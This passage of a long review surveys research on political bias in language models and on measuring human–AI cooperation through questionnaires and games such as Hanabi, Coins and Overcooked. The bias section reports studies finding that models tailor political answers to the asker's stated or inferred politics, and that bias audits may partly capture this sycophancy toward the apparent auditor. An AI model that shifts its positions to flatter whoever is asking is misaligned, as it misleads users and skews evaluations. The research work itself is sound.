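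A model's score is the average of respondents' judgments, with a Democratic slant counted as −1, a Republican slant as +1 and no slant as 0. For example, a model scores −0.17 if 30% of judgments find a Democratic slant, 13% find a Republican slant and the rest find none. OpenAI's o3 model scored −0.17 in the study, and respondents saw a Democratic slant on 27 of the 30 topics and none on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, with a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and none on 21. A model can therefore average near zero even if respondents see opposite slants on different topics.

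*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI had the second strongest, although Musk has promoted them as an alternative to "woke" AI. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral on average. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that when the researchers repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025, xAI's Grok came out furthest left and only Gemini did not lean noticeably left.

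### What agreement between the parties adds

Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, so respondents' own politics affected their judgments. But Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in the models from seven of the eight companies. In the later round, they saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five major models.

Suppose an answer's true position is −0.15 on a scale where zero is midway between the parties and negative numbers are to the left, and that partisanship shifts each side's judgment by 0.10 in opposite directions. Republicans will rate the answer −0.25 and Democrats −0.05. A sample split equally between the parties gives the correct average of −0.15, while one that is 70% Republican gives −0.19. If the answer were exactly in the middle, Republicans would rate it −0.10 and Democrats +0.10, so when both parties place an answer on the left, this kind of partisan distortion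 can't be the whole explanation.

Democrats and Republicans can agree about an answer's slant and both be wrong. Respondents of both parties may have heard that AI leans left and expected to find it. They may also share an idea of the political centre that people elsewhere would reject. An answer in favour of universal public health insurance could look left-wing to both parties and ordinary in much of Europe. The two parties can also agree on the direction of a slant but disagree about whether the answer is unfair, since a Democrat who says that an answer favours her party may not be complaining.

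### Perception as a standard

Hall argues for using public perception on the grounds that contested political questions have no ground truth. Researchers can compare answers with one another, but not with a known unbiased answer. Somebody still has to decide what counts as neutral, and Hall would rather the public decide than the government or a few technology executives. He also argues that people's perceptions determine whether they will trust AI on politics.

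One objection is that an accurate answer can look slanted. If one party's supporters mostly reject a well-established finding, they will see bias in any answer that reports it plainly. Training a model to reduce its slant score could then make it vaguer about the facts. Hall concedes to Harrison that what users find neutral may be incorrect, and that some facts and principles should outweigh perceptions of slant.

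The choice of questions limits this problem. People can agree on the facts about the death penalty and still disagree about which values matter most. However, whether executions deter murder is partly an empirical question. The researchers planned further tests on topics with clear facts, and Hall said people might hear bias in a plain statement of fact.

The researchers also tried instructing models to be neutral. Respondents then saw less left-leaning slant, and the change was largest among Republicans. Respondents also rated the neutral answers as better and were more willing to use the models that wrote them. The answers changed in substance as well as tone. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba had originally argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning deterrence or victims' families. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments on both sides.

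The neutral answers also contained more words such as "balance" and "complex", and a model that had only learned to hedge might win some of the same approval. Hall recalls that in February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide, which is a terrible answer even though it isn't partisan.

### Approval from both sides

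In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for the answer that people on both sides of an issue approve of as highly and as equally as possible. They prefer this standard to an absence of slant partly because a refusal to answer could also have no slant. They first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. From those that remain, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

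The survey covered 20 issues and asked each of 7,434 Americans about four of them. For each issue, participants stated their own position, read one AI answer to a question adapted from Reddit, and rated it. The answers included the default replies of five models and three kinds that GPT-5.4 was instructed to write: one supporting each side, and a balanced one with a paragraph for each. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

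| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Four of the five default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives. Approval of Grok's answers was low and nearly equal in both groups overall, though its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation.

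Stray and colleagues found that people approved of balanced answers slightly less than answers that argued only their own side. This seems to conflict with Hall's finding that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to unslanted answers. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Hall relied on respondents to identify the unslanted answers, and people may not notice a slant they agree with, whereas Stray and colleagues decided in advance which answers were one-sided.

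Responses to their fairness question support this suspicion. Average agreement that "This AI response is fair" was no more than 2% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took the participant's own side, so people found an answer that left out their opponents' views about as fair as one that included them. Similarly, people rated decision algorithms as fairer when the decision favored them.

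The survey also asked about approval, bias, trust and whether the answer included the participant's view. The replies correlated strongly, and Stray and colleagues conclude that the questions all measured ideologically motivated approval. A fairness question on its own therefore does little here to distinguish perceived fairness from approval. Comparing the two sides' replies is more informative because it shows who approved of the answer.

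Even equal approval from both sides can be the wrong target on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying the question did not have two sides. Someone who considers a policy gravely wrong has no reason to accept an answer that presents it as one reasonable option.

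### Political questionnaires for the model

Researchers can avoid human raters by giving a political questionnaire to the model itself. They often use questions from opinion polls or the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. This method is inexpensive and easy to repeat. The results usually place models on the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether the result of a political bias audit depends on who seems to be asking. They collected 30,990 responses from six models to the Political Compass Test, a shorter quiz and 1,540 Pew Research Center poll questions. For each poll question, they measured how far a model's answers were from Democrats' answers and from Republicans' answers. This distance is the amount of probability that would have to move along the answer scale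 to turn one set of answers into the other.

All six models leaned left on all three instruments when given no information about the asker. The team then added one sentence before each of the 500 poll questions that most divide the parties. This sentence identified the asker as a conservative Republican in one version, a progressive Democrat in another, and an academic who studies AI in a third.

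| Stated asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Academic researcher | within 5 points of the figure for no stated asker |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The ranges cover the six models. All of them moved to the Republican side when the asker was a conservative Republican, although the questions and answer options were the same, which is a form of sycophancy. A single score is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will answer a user who has revealed her politics.

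Törnberg and Schimmel also suspect that the usual result partly reflects sycophancy, because models infer from a bare multiple-choice question that an academic is asking. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. In a separate test on 30 questions, they asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear. The models chose the Democratic option 75% of the time when they had no information about the asker, and 87% when the asker was a progressive Democrat.

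Another test by Törnberg and Schimmel limits this explanation. On the same 30 questions, they described the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey. If the left-leaning answers were mainly tailored to academics, this description should have moved the models well to the right. It moved them by only 0.035 on the distance measure, while describing the asker as a conservative Republican moved them by 0.47. They accept that the models do lean left under the standard prompt, and much of that lean seems to remain when the asker is more ordinary.

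The models may also have taken "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel think this explains only part of the shift, because the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, whereas they would expect a committed model to resist an instruction. But following the instruction could produce the same pattern. If every model answered as a conservative when asked, they would all end up in about the same place, and those that started furthest left would have moved the most.

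The Political Compass Test has 36 statements that lean right and 20 that lean left, so a model that tends to agree with everything will score too far to the right. This makes left-leaning scores on the test more convincing. A more basic limitation of political questionnaires is that few users make a chatbot choose from a list of options. A model may pick the liberal option when forced and still write a balanced essay on the same topic.

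### The laboratories' own tests

AI companies test longer answers and use another model to judge them. They have a strong interest in the results because, as Stray and colleagues note, the White House required government contractors in July 2025 to use "ideologically neutral" AI.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 prompts. They cover 100 topics, each in five versions that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults:

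- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying that view;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged prompts produced more bias, and charged liberal prompts produced the most.

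OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all replies showed signs of political bias. But most replies in the sample had nothing to do with politics. If one in 200 were political, 0.01% of all replies would be 2% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model helps both political sides equally well, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that make similar requests from opposing positions. A model fails on a pair if, for example, it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses and was also one of the models tested. It scored 94%, below Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%), Grok 4 (96%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), and above GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%).

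The companies still use these tests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 score 95% and 96%. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) still cites the company's 2025 test.

Hall objects that companies should not grade themselves, and that a model may miss biases it shares with the model it is grading. Anthropic checked for this by having other models grade some of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This is evidence of reliability, but two models trained on much the same text could agree and both be wrong. The two models also differed in what they counted as even-handed. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed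 when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

Some direct evidence suggests that models are poor judges of slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that models' ratings often differed from their survey respondents' ratings. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models frequently labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. Anthropic's grader has a somewhat different task, since it compares the quality of two answers without having to place either on a political scale.

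### Where the methods agree and disagree

Most models lean left by default, according to both human raters and questionnaires. Both the laboratories' tests and the work of Stray and colleagues found that models do worse when the user's question is politically charged. But the methods give very different results for which models are the most neutral.

| Model family | Approval gap in favour of liberals (Stray and colleagues) | Political Compass score, from −2 (left) to +2 (right) (Törnberg and Schimmel) | Even-handedness (Anthropic) |
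|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0.01 | not tested | 96% |
| Claude | 0.06 | −1.10 to −1.18 | 94% |
| Gemini | 0.07 | −1.23 | 97% |
| Llama | 0.10 | −0.42 | 66% |
| GPT | 0.12 | −1.10 to −1.18 | 89% |

Llama 4 Maverick was closest to the centre on the questionnaire but scored by far the worst in Anthropic's test of whether models help both sides equally. Gemini tied for furthest left on the questionnaire but came top in Anthropic's test, and respondents in the perceived-slant study found Google's models the least slanted. The two families with the largest approval gaps also have the lowest even-handedness scores, so human approval matches Anthropic's test better than the questionnaire does. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison covers five families and uses different versions of most of them in different columns.

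The results for Grok are the hardest to reconcile. Respondents placed it furthest left in late summer 2025, yet it scored 96% in Anthropic's test that autumn and had almost no approval gap in 2026. xAI changed the model between some of these tests, but the methods also measure different things. A model can argue either side equally well on request and still give a left-leaning answer when not asked to take a side.

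The methods also give different estimates of how large the bias is. OpenAI's researchers told Axios that the public probably perceives more bias than they had measured (*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025). The public may be too quick to see bias, or OpenAI's test may miss some of what people notice. A later Washington Post test found a large slant even without public raters. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% (The Decoder, *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*). But the newspaper limited answers to 30 words (AInauten, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*), which leaves little room for a second side.

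The respondents in the perceived-slant study rated models' answers to an unidentified user. Real users often reveal their politics, and Törnberg and Schimmel found that models then change their answers. A chatbot that favoured the politics of whoever was asking could look fair to both Democrats and Republicans, as long as each saw only their own conversations. Researchers would have to show each side the answers the other side receives to detect this.

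## A questionnaire for perceived cooperation

Cooperation is harder to judge from the outside than political slant, so researchers often ask the person who has just worked with the system. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth et al., 2026) presents two questionnaires for this purpose. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale (PCS) covers how the partner behaved during one piece of joint work, and the Teaming Perception Scale (TPS) covers the sense of being a team. The researchers, from Honda Research Institute Europe and the University of Lübeck, tested the scales in three studies with a total of 409 people.

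### From eight traits to fourteen items

The PCS comes from joint activity theory, which describes how people work together with other people or with machines. In a joint activity, the parties agree to pursue a shared goal, and what each one does depends on what the other does. For example, two people carrying a sofa down a staircase need common ground (both know where it is going), interpredictability (each can guess the other's next step) and directability (both stop when one of them shouts).

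Specialists in human–machine teamwork had already used the theory to list eight traits of a good partner. Attig and colleagues turned each trait into one or more plainly worded statements that all begin "I had the feeling that". The table pairs each trait with a statement whose wording fits it.

| Trait | What a good partner does | Example: "I had the feeling that the agent..." |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | makes its state and intentions plain | "made clear what it wanted to achieve" |
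| Monitorability | lets others follow progress and signals trouble | "could detect difficulties on the way to achieving the goal" |
| Communicativeness | is informative, polite and aware of context | "could adapt its communication to a specific situation" |
| Self-assessment | knows its limits and when to lead or follow | "was able to take or hand over the initiative by itself" |
| Reliability | behaves predictably and dependably | "was dependable" |
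| Directability | responds to outside guidance | "was able to react to external guidance" |
| Selectivity | concentrates on what matters most | "was able to indicate the most important information" |
| Coordination | manages how the partners' tasks fit together | "tried to solve problems that arose during our cooperation" |

Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("completely disagree") to 6 ("completely agree"). A second version replaces "the agent" with "the person", so that researchers can compare machines with human partners.

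Attig and colleagues chose the opening words because users have to infer many of these traits from the agent's behavior. For example, users can't see whether the agent has detected a difficulty, only whether it acts as if it had. With this wording, respondents report their own experience, so a high score is not direct evidence that the agent detected anything.

The scale began with 15 statements. The researchers dropped the one about whether the agent realised that the two partners had different approaches to the goal. In the first study, answers to it correlated only weakly with the rest of the scale when the partner was a human (0.32) or a rule-based program (0.28). The correlation for every other statement was at least 0.52 in both cases. Players were also less sure how to answer it than any other statement on the scale. They were playing a card game that allowed no discussion of strategy,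 so they had little evidence of what their partner had realised.

Removing the statement also improved the statistical fit for three of the four chatbots in the second study, so the problem wasn't limited to the card game. But noticing that a partner is taking a different approach seems to be part of cooperation, and the shorter scale no longer measures it.

The TPS is based instead on the evolutionary theory of cooperation, in which cooperating means accepting a loss so that someone else benefits. Three of its nine statements are about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), three are about the respondent ("I supported the agent") and three are about the partner ("The agent put aside its goals in favor of me").

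### Hanabi with a human and two programs

In the first study, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players build ordered sequences of cards. They can't see their own cards and must rely on a limited number of hints from their partner. Each student played two games with another person, two with a program called Piers and two with a program called Rainbow. Piers follows rules that its designers derived from human play. Rainbow learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, while playing with Piers. Programs trained with a single partner often play badly with anyone else.

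The researchers predicted that students would rate the human highest and Rainbow lowest, and they did.

| Average rating, from 1 to 6 | Human | Rule-based program | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity (PCS) | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Sense of being a team (TPS) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution (TPS) | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution (TPS) | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

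The two programs' PCS scores differed by 1.3 points, or about 1.2 standard deviations. The human's and the rule-based program's scores differed by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the difference between their scores on the TPS as a whole was not statistically significant.

The researchers told students whether each partner was a person or a program only after both games with that partner, just before the questionnaires. Knowing this couldn't affect how the students played, but it could affect their ratings. A student who had enjoyed the games might rate her partner lower after learning it was a program, which could explain some or all of the 0.4-point gap between the human and Piers. It can't explain the much larger gap between Piers and Rainbow, because students knew both were programs when they rated them.

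The two versions of the questionnaire would have revealed the partner's identity anyway, because one uses "the person" and the other "the agent". With the wording "my partner", the researchers could have collected ratings before telling the students whether their partner was a person or an agent.

### A fact-checking chatbot and a trip planner

The second study applied the scales to more ordinary work. It recruited 182 people online to check short encyclopedia articles for errors using four versions of a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini. The "Focused" version did what the user wanted and nothing more. The "Augmented" version also supplied sources for its corrections without being asked. The "Conflicted" version corrected errors but also simplified the text, which the user did not want. The "Failed" version did not help with the facts at all, though it implied it could correct spelling. Each person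 did three tasks with each version and then rated it.

*Understanding successful human–AI teaming* (Attig, Winzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people saw the Augmented version as better than the other three. Users welcomed a chatbot that acted on its own initiative as long as its additions served their goal. Comparing the Augmented and Conflicted versions tests a cooperation scale better than comparing Piers and Rainbow, because the first two both did more than the user asked but differed in whether the extra work helped.

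The third study involved 133 electric-car drivers and Tesla's trip planner, which recommends routes and charging stops. Attig and colleagues chose the planner as a borderline case, to see whether the PCS still worked for something closer to a tool. They left out the TPS because the planner has too little agency for anyone to feel part of a team with it.

### Reliability and fit

The PCS is very reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha that averaged 0.93 and ranged from 0.90 for the Augmented chatbot to 0.96 for the Failed one. The high average more likely comes from the scale's length than from redundant items, which can also raise alpha, because 14 items with an average correlation of only about 0.49 are enough to produce an alpha of 0.93.

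Attig and colleagues intended the 14 items to measure a single quality, so they tested a one-factor model on each of the eight sets of ratings. They treated a CFI of at least 0.90 as acceptable and an RMSEA above 0.10 as unacceptable. Most results were acceptable or close to it, but the CFI was 0.80 and the RMSEA 0.12 for the Augmented chatbot. Both cutoffs are lenient. Only the Failed chatbot's ratings would meet the stricter CFI cutoff that Scharowski and colleagues applied to the trust scale, and none of the eight sets would meet their RMSEA cutoff.

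The model fits worst for the chatbot that people liked best, which is awkward because designers are trying to build that kind of partner. This may be because people see a useless partner as bad in every way but notice more separate qualities in a good one. For instance, the Augmented chatbot may have seemed helpful but hard to predict, because it added things nobody had requested. Attig and colleagues accept that the scale's structure may depend partly on the context.

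The researchers present it as a practical benefit that the same items can be used to rate machines and people. Comparing those ratings requires measurement invariance. The researchers fitted the model to each set of ratings separately, which is a first step, but they did not report a formal test of invariance. The 0.4-point gap between the human and Piers could therefore partly reflect a difference in how students understood the statements, such as what makes a program "dependable".

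### Cooperation or competence

Students would probably have ranked the three Hanabi partners in the same order if the PCS had measured only how well each one played. To find out whether the scale measures something distinct, the researchers compared its scores with scores from other questionnaires. Two of these concerned warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they are capable), the main dimensions on which people judge one another.

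Every correlation was positive, averaging 0.53 with usefulness, 0.57 with warmth, 0.66 with trustworthiness and 0.68 with a scale of how transparent and predictable the system seemed. The correlation with competence had the highest average, 0.74, and reached 0.84 when the partner was human.

Even 0.84 understates the overlap, because random errors weaken the observed correlation between any two scales. Suppose each score is a true score plus an error, and the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to one another. Reliability is then the share of a scale's variance that comes from true scores. The errors add nothing to the covariance of the two scales, but they do increase the variance of each, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. The observed correlation is therefore smaller than the true one by a factor equal to the square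 root of the product of the reliabilities. Dividing by that factor reverses the effect:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

The reliability of the PCS for human partners was 0.95. For the warmth and competence scales, Attig and colleagues report only that alpha lay between 0.80 and 0.97 across all the conditions, so take 0.90 as an illustration:

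0.84 / √(0.95 × 0.90) = 0.84 / 0.925 ≈ 0.91

On this estimate, the two scales share about 83% of their true variance. The corrected correlation would be 0.88 if the competence scale's reliability was 0.97, and 0.96 if it was 0.80.

There is no agreed point at which two scales stop being distinct. Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters found in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales* that researchers use various criteria, some of them problematic. One common rule requires the upper end of the confidence interval for another estimate of the corrected correlation to be below 0.9. It appears in *Discriminant Validity Assessment and Heterotrait-monotrait Ratio of Correlations (HTMT)*, part of the documentation for the statistics program SmartPLS. With 94 students, the interval around 0.91 runs from roughly 0.83 to 0.96, so by that standard nobody has shown that the students judged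 their human partner's cooperation separately from his or her competence.

The overlap was smaller for machines. The corrected figures below use each condition's own reliability for the PCS and the same illustrative 0.90 for the competence scale.

| Partner | Observed correlation with competence | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Rule-based Hanabi program | 0.76 | 0.83 |
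| Learned Hanabi program | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Focused chatbot | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Augmented chatbot | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Conflicted chatbot | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Failed chatbot | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The evidence that the PCS measures something distinct is therefore stronger for AI systems, its main purpose, than for people. The corrected figures may also be too high. Respondents filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting, so a good mood or a habit of choosing high numbers could have raised their scores on both scales. The correction assumes there is no such shared error and magnifies any that exists. Attig and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that future studies give the questionnaires at different times. The correction formula is also only approximate for the rank correlations they used.

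They could fairly reply that competence is part of being a good partner, and that they define perceived cooperativity to include capability. In Hanabi, it is hard to imagine a player being competent but uncooperative, or the reverse, because a player who can't interpret hints is both a poor player and a poor partner. In other settings the two are easy to separate, as with a brilliant colleague who ignores everything you say or a willing one who is no help.

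The PCS has difficulty measuring that difference because seven of its 14 items concern what the agent "could" or "was able to" do, and only one concerns what it "tried" to do. For human partners, PCS scores correlated at just 0.55 with warmth, so they followed perceived ability much more closely than perceived goodwill. A researcher who wants to know whether users think a chatbot is on their side would need other questions.

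The two new scales also overlap with each other. After correction for measurement error, using the reliabilities that Attig and colleagues report, the PCS and the team items of the TPS correlate at 0.84 to 0.91 for the three Hanabi partners and at 0.70 to 0.76 for the four chatbots. The researchers expect a sense of being a team to develop over repeated work together, and participants who did only a few short tasks had little chance to form one distinct from their impression of a single session.

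### Rating one's own cooperation

The three TPS items about the respondent had low internal consistency. Their alpha was 0.40 with the human partner, 0.50 with Piers and 0.37 with Rainbow. The small number of items does not explain the low values, because the three items about the team had an alpha of at least 0.88 with the same partners.

Students rated their own contribution at 4.5 to 4.7 on average with every partner, while their ratings of the partner's contribution fell from 4.4 to 2.4. With Rainbow, students who rated their own contribution higher tended to rate the program as less competent (a correlation of −0.36). Attig and colleagues suspect that the items reflect a stable and flattering view of oneself, but also note that Hanabi gives players no way to stop cooperating, so most players may have been right to say that they contributed. One item, about putting aside one's own goals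 for the partner's, makes little sense in a game where both players have the same goal. Alpha was higher (0.57 to 0.78) with the chatbots, where people could choose how much effort to make.

These items can distort the overall TPS score. Rainbow averaged 2.8 on the team items and 2.4 on the partner items, but students' generous ratings of themselves raised the total to 3.3. Attig and colleagues recommend reporting the three parts separately and using the total only if its alpha is at least 0.80. Rainbow's total had an alpha of 0.81, so this threshold would not have prevented the distortion.

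### What the scales are for

Attig and colleagues designed both scales to measure the experience of cooperating rather than its results. In an earlier paper about a pilot version, *More than Task Performance* (Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues, 2024), they argued that performance alone is not a sufficient standard once designers treat AI agents as teammates. Other Hanabi research supports this view. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* reports that players clearly preferred a rule-based partner to a learned one that scored about as well, and Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) found that game scores predicted players' preferences less well than other measures did.

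The researchers suggest using the scales to evaluate AI systems, to compare them with human partners, and to check whether an experiment has made one partner seem more cooperative than another. They also hope designers will use individual items to diagnose problems. For example, if users rate an agent as communicative but unpredictable, its designers know to work on its predictability.

The Hanabi ratings only modestly support that last use. Students rated Piers better than Rainbow on all 14 items, with averages between 3.3 and 4.3 for Piers and between 2.1 and 2.9 for Rainbow. They seem to have formed a general impression of each program and applied it to every statement. Still, Rainbow's lowest averages were for being dependable and keeping the player informed, so a designer could reasonably start there.

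Attig and colleagues did not compare any of the ratings with what happened in the games, although Hanabi gives every pair a score. They call for such comparisons and suggest looking at task performance, error rates, how often people follow or override the AI's suggestions, and whether they say "we" when describing the work. So far, the evidence for the scales is that their ratings agree with other ratings and rank partners in the expected order.

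The trip-planner study comes closest to linking perceived cooperation with behaviour. In *Understanding the charging behavior of electric vehicle drivers on long-distance trips*, Stattkus-Fortange, Attig and colleagues (2026) found that drivers who rated the planner as more cooperative said they changed its recommendations less often. But the online study measured both at the same time, and drivers' accounts of their habits are weaker evidence than a log from the car. The finding also has more than one possible explanation. Drivers may keep a cooperative planner's route because it suits them, or they may rate the planner as cooperative because they have never tried to change its route.

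## Cooperation games: what players say and what they do

In a computer game, researchers can record every move an AI partner makes and compare those moves with what the human player says about the partner. Attig and colleagues did not do this with their Hanabi ratings, but other researchers have compared players' opinions with scores, choices or moves in Coins, Hanabi and Overcooked.

### Coins and the choice to play on

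In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) used a game in which two players of different colours move around a small room while coins in both colours keep appearing. A player earns one point for picking up any coin, but if it is in the other player's colour, that player loses two points.

Suppose ten coins of each colour appear. If both players collect only their own colour, each earns 10 points. If both take whichever coin is nearest and each ends up with five of each colour, each earns 10 points but loses 10, finishing with zero. But a player always gains a point by taking the other's coin, so cooperating means giving up a small gain to spare the other player a larger loss.

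The researchers trained AI agents to maximise a mixture of the two players' points:

agent's reward = own points × cos θ + partner's points × sin θ

For a selfish agent, θ is 0°, so only its own points count and every coin is worth 1. For a prosocial agent, θ is 45°, so each player's points have a weight of about 0.71. A coin in its own colour is worth 0.71, but a coin in its partner's colour is worth 0.71 × (1 − 2) = −0.71, so the agent learns to leave it alone. There were two agents of each type, and the researchers made one of each pair clumsy by replacing about half its moves with random ones.

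The researchers had set each agent's goals and skill, so they could check players' impressions against them. After each one-minute round, players rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent their partner was, on five-point scales. In the first study, with 101 people, the prosocial agents scored 1.8 points higher on warmth than the selfish ones, and the steady agents scored half a point higher on competence than the clumsy ones. So people could recognise unselfish play from a minute of silent movement around a room. They also judged the selfish agents slightly more competent than the prosocial ones.

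In the first two studies, players stated which of two partners they preferred. The second study added two points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points, since people react more strongly to losses than to gains. The third study used the same payoffs but measured revealed preferences. Each person played one round with one agent, rated it, and then chose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. Evolutionary biologists and economists call this a partner-choice test. Players earned money for points, so a bad choice could reduce their earnings.

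McKee and colleagues tested which predicted these preferences better, the player's score with each agent or the player's ratings of the agent's warmth and competence. The table shows R², which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the predictions fit better.

| Study | Players | Preference | R² using score | R² using ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | stated | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| 2 | 99 | stated | 0.214 | 0.496 |
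| 3 | 301 | chose to play on or alone | 0.101 | 0.242 |

Perceived warmth accounted for most of this. In the third study, each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of staying with an agent by 2.10. A player with a 50% chance of staying with one agent would have had a 68% chance with an agent that seemed one point warmer. Perceived competence made no detectable difference.

In the first two studies, players liked a partner slightly less if it seemed more competent, which McKee and colleagues had not expected. This result makes some sense in a game where the partner may be a rival. Players preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady selfish one, which was better at taking their coins.

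McKee and colleagues argue that people's wish to please the researcher affects partner choice less than it affects stated preference. Partner choice also resembles the decision to adopt or abandon an AI product. Stated preferences and partner choices followed much the same pattern, which suggests that people were not just being polite about the agents. However, each study had different participants, so nobody knows how often a person's stated preference would have matched their choice.

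The comparison also somewhat favored the ratings over the score. The screen showed only the three most recent coin pickups and no running total, so players had to guess how well they were doing. They rated the agent just before deciding whether to keep it, and some may have wanted their decision to match their rating.

Even a revealed preference for a partner does not show that the two players cooperated. An agent that never takes its partner's coins appeals equally to people who want to cooperate with it and people who want to exploit it. One participant admitted to stealing an agent's coins "because it was easy" and felt bad about it.

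### Hanabi partners and their scores

Players can't exploit each other in Hanabi because they share a single score. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* describes an experiment in which 29 people played three games with each of two programs. SmartBot follows handwritten rules. Other-Play was trained with a reinforcement learning method intended to help it work with unfamiliar partners. Players did not know which program they were playing with.

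Teams' scores with SmartBot and with Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but players preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it easier to understand and considered it the better player. Three people gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed, although they had scored much higher with Other-Play. Out of a possible 75 points over three games, one scored 57 with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot, another 68 and 48, and the third 70 and 35.

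Those players may have been right about their partners. The researchers did not control how the cards were dealt, and some deals are much easier than others, so a total from three games is a noisy measure of a partner's quality. Players could also see things the score does not record, such as whether the program acted on their hints. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, perhaps because it did not follow the conventions they were used to.

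In a later and larger experiment, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two of eight agents. Some learned agents were among the most highly rated, so people do not dislike learned partners in general. But the team's score still predicted ratings of teamwork only weakly. The correlation was 0.35 (about 12% of the variation in ratings), or 0.20 (about 4%) when an agent that moved at random was excluded.

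Players in this experiment could also press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. Of the presses that came after the agent played a card, 43% followed a card already known to be unplayable. Many complaints therefore had a clear basis in the game record, even though the final score was a poor guide to what people thought.

### Overcooked with and without forced teamwork

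Overcooked is the most thoroughly studied of the three games. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that use it to study how AI agents cooperate with partners they have never met. In the game, two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both receive the same reward for each soup.

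A shared reward does not measure how much each player contributed. In a cooking game, one cook can make every soup while the other stands idle, and a person may compensate for an agent that ignores her. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore analysed the cooks' moves as well as their reward. They tested four agents (COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP) that had been trained with varied simulated partners and rewarded for serving soup.

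The researchers used two kitchens, one where cooperation is required and one where it is optional. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks and neither can reach everything needed to make a soup, so they have to pass ingredients across. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can walk round a central counter and either can make soup alone, although passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them round.

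### An onion on the counter

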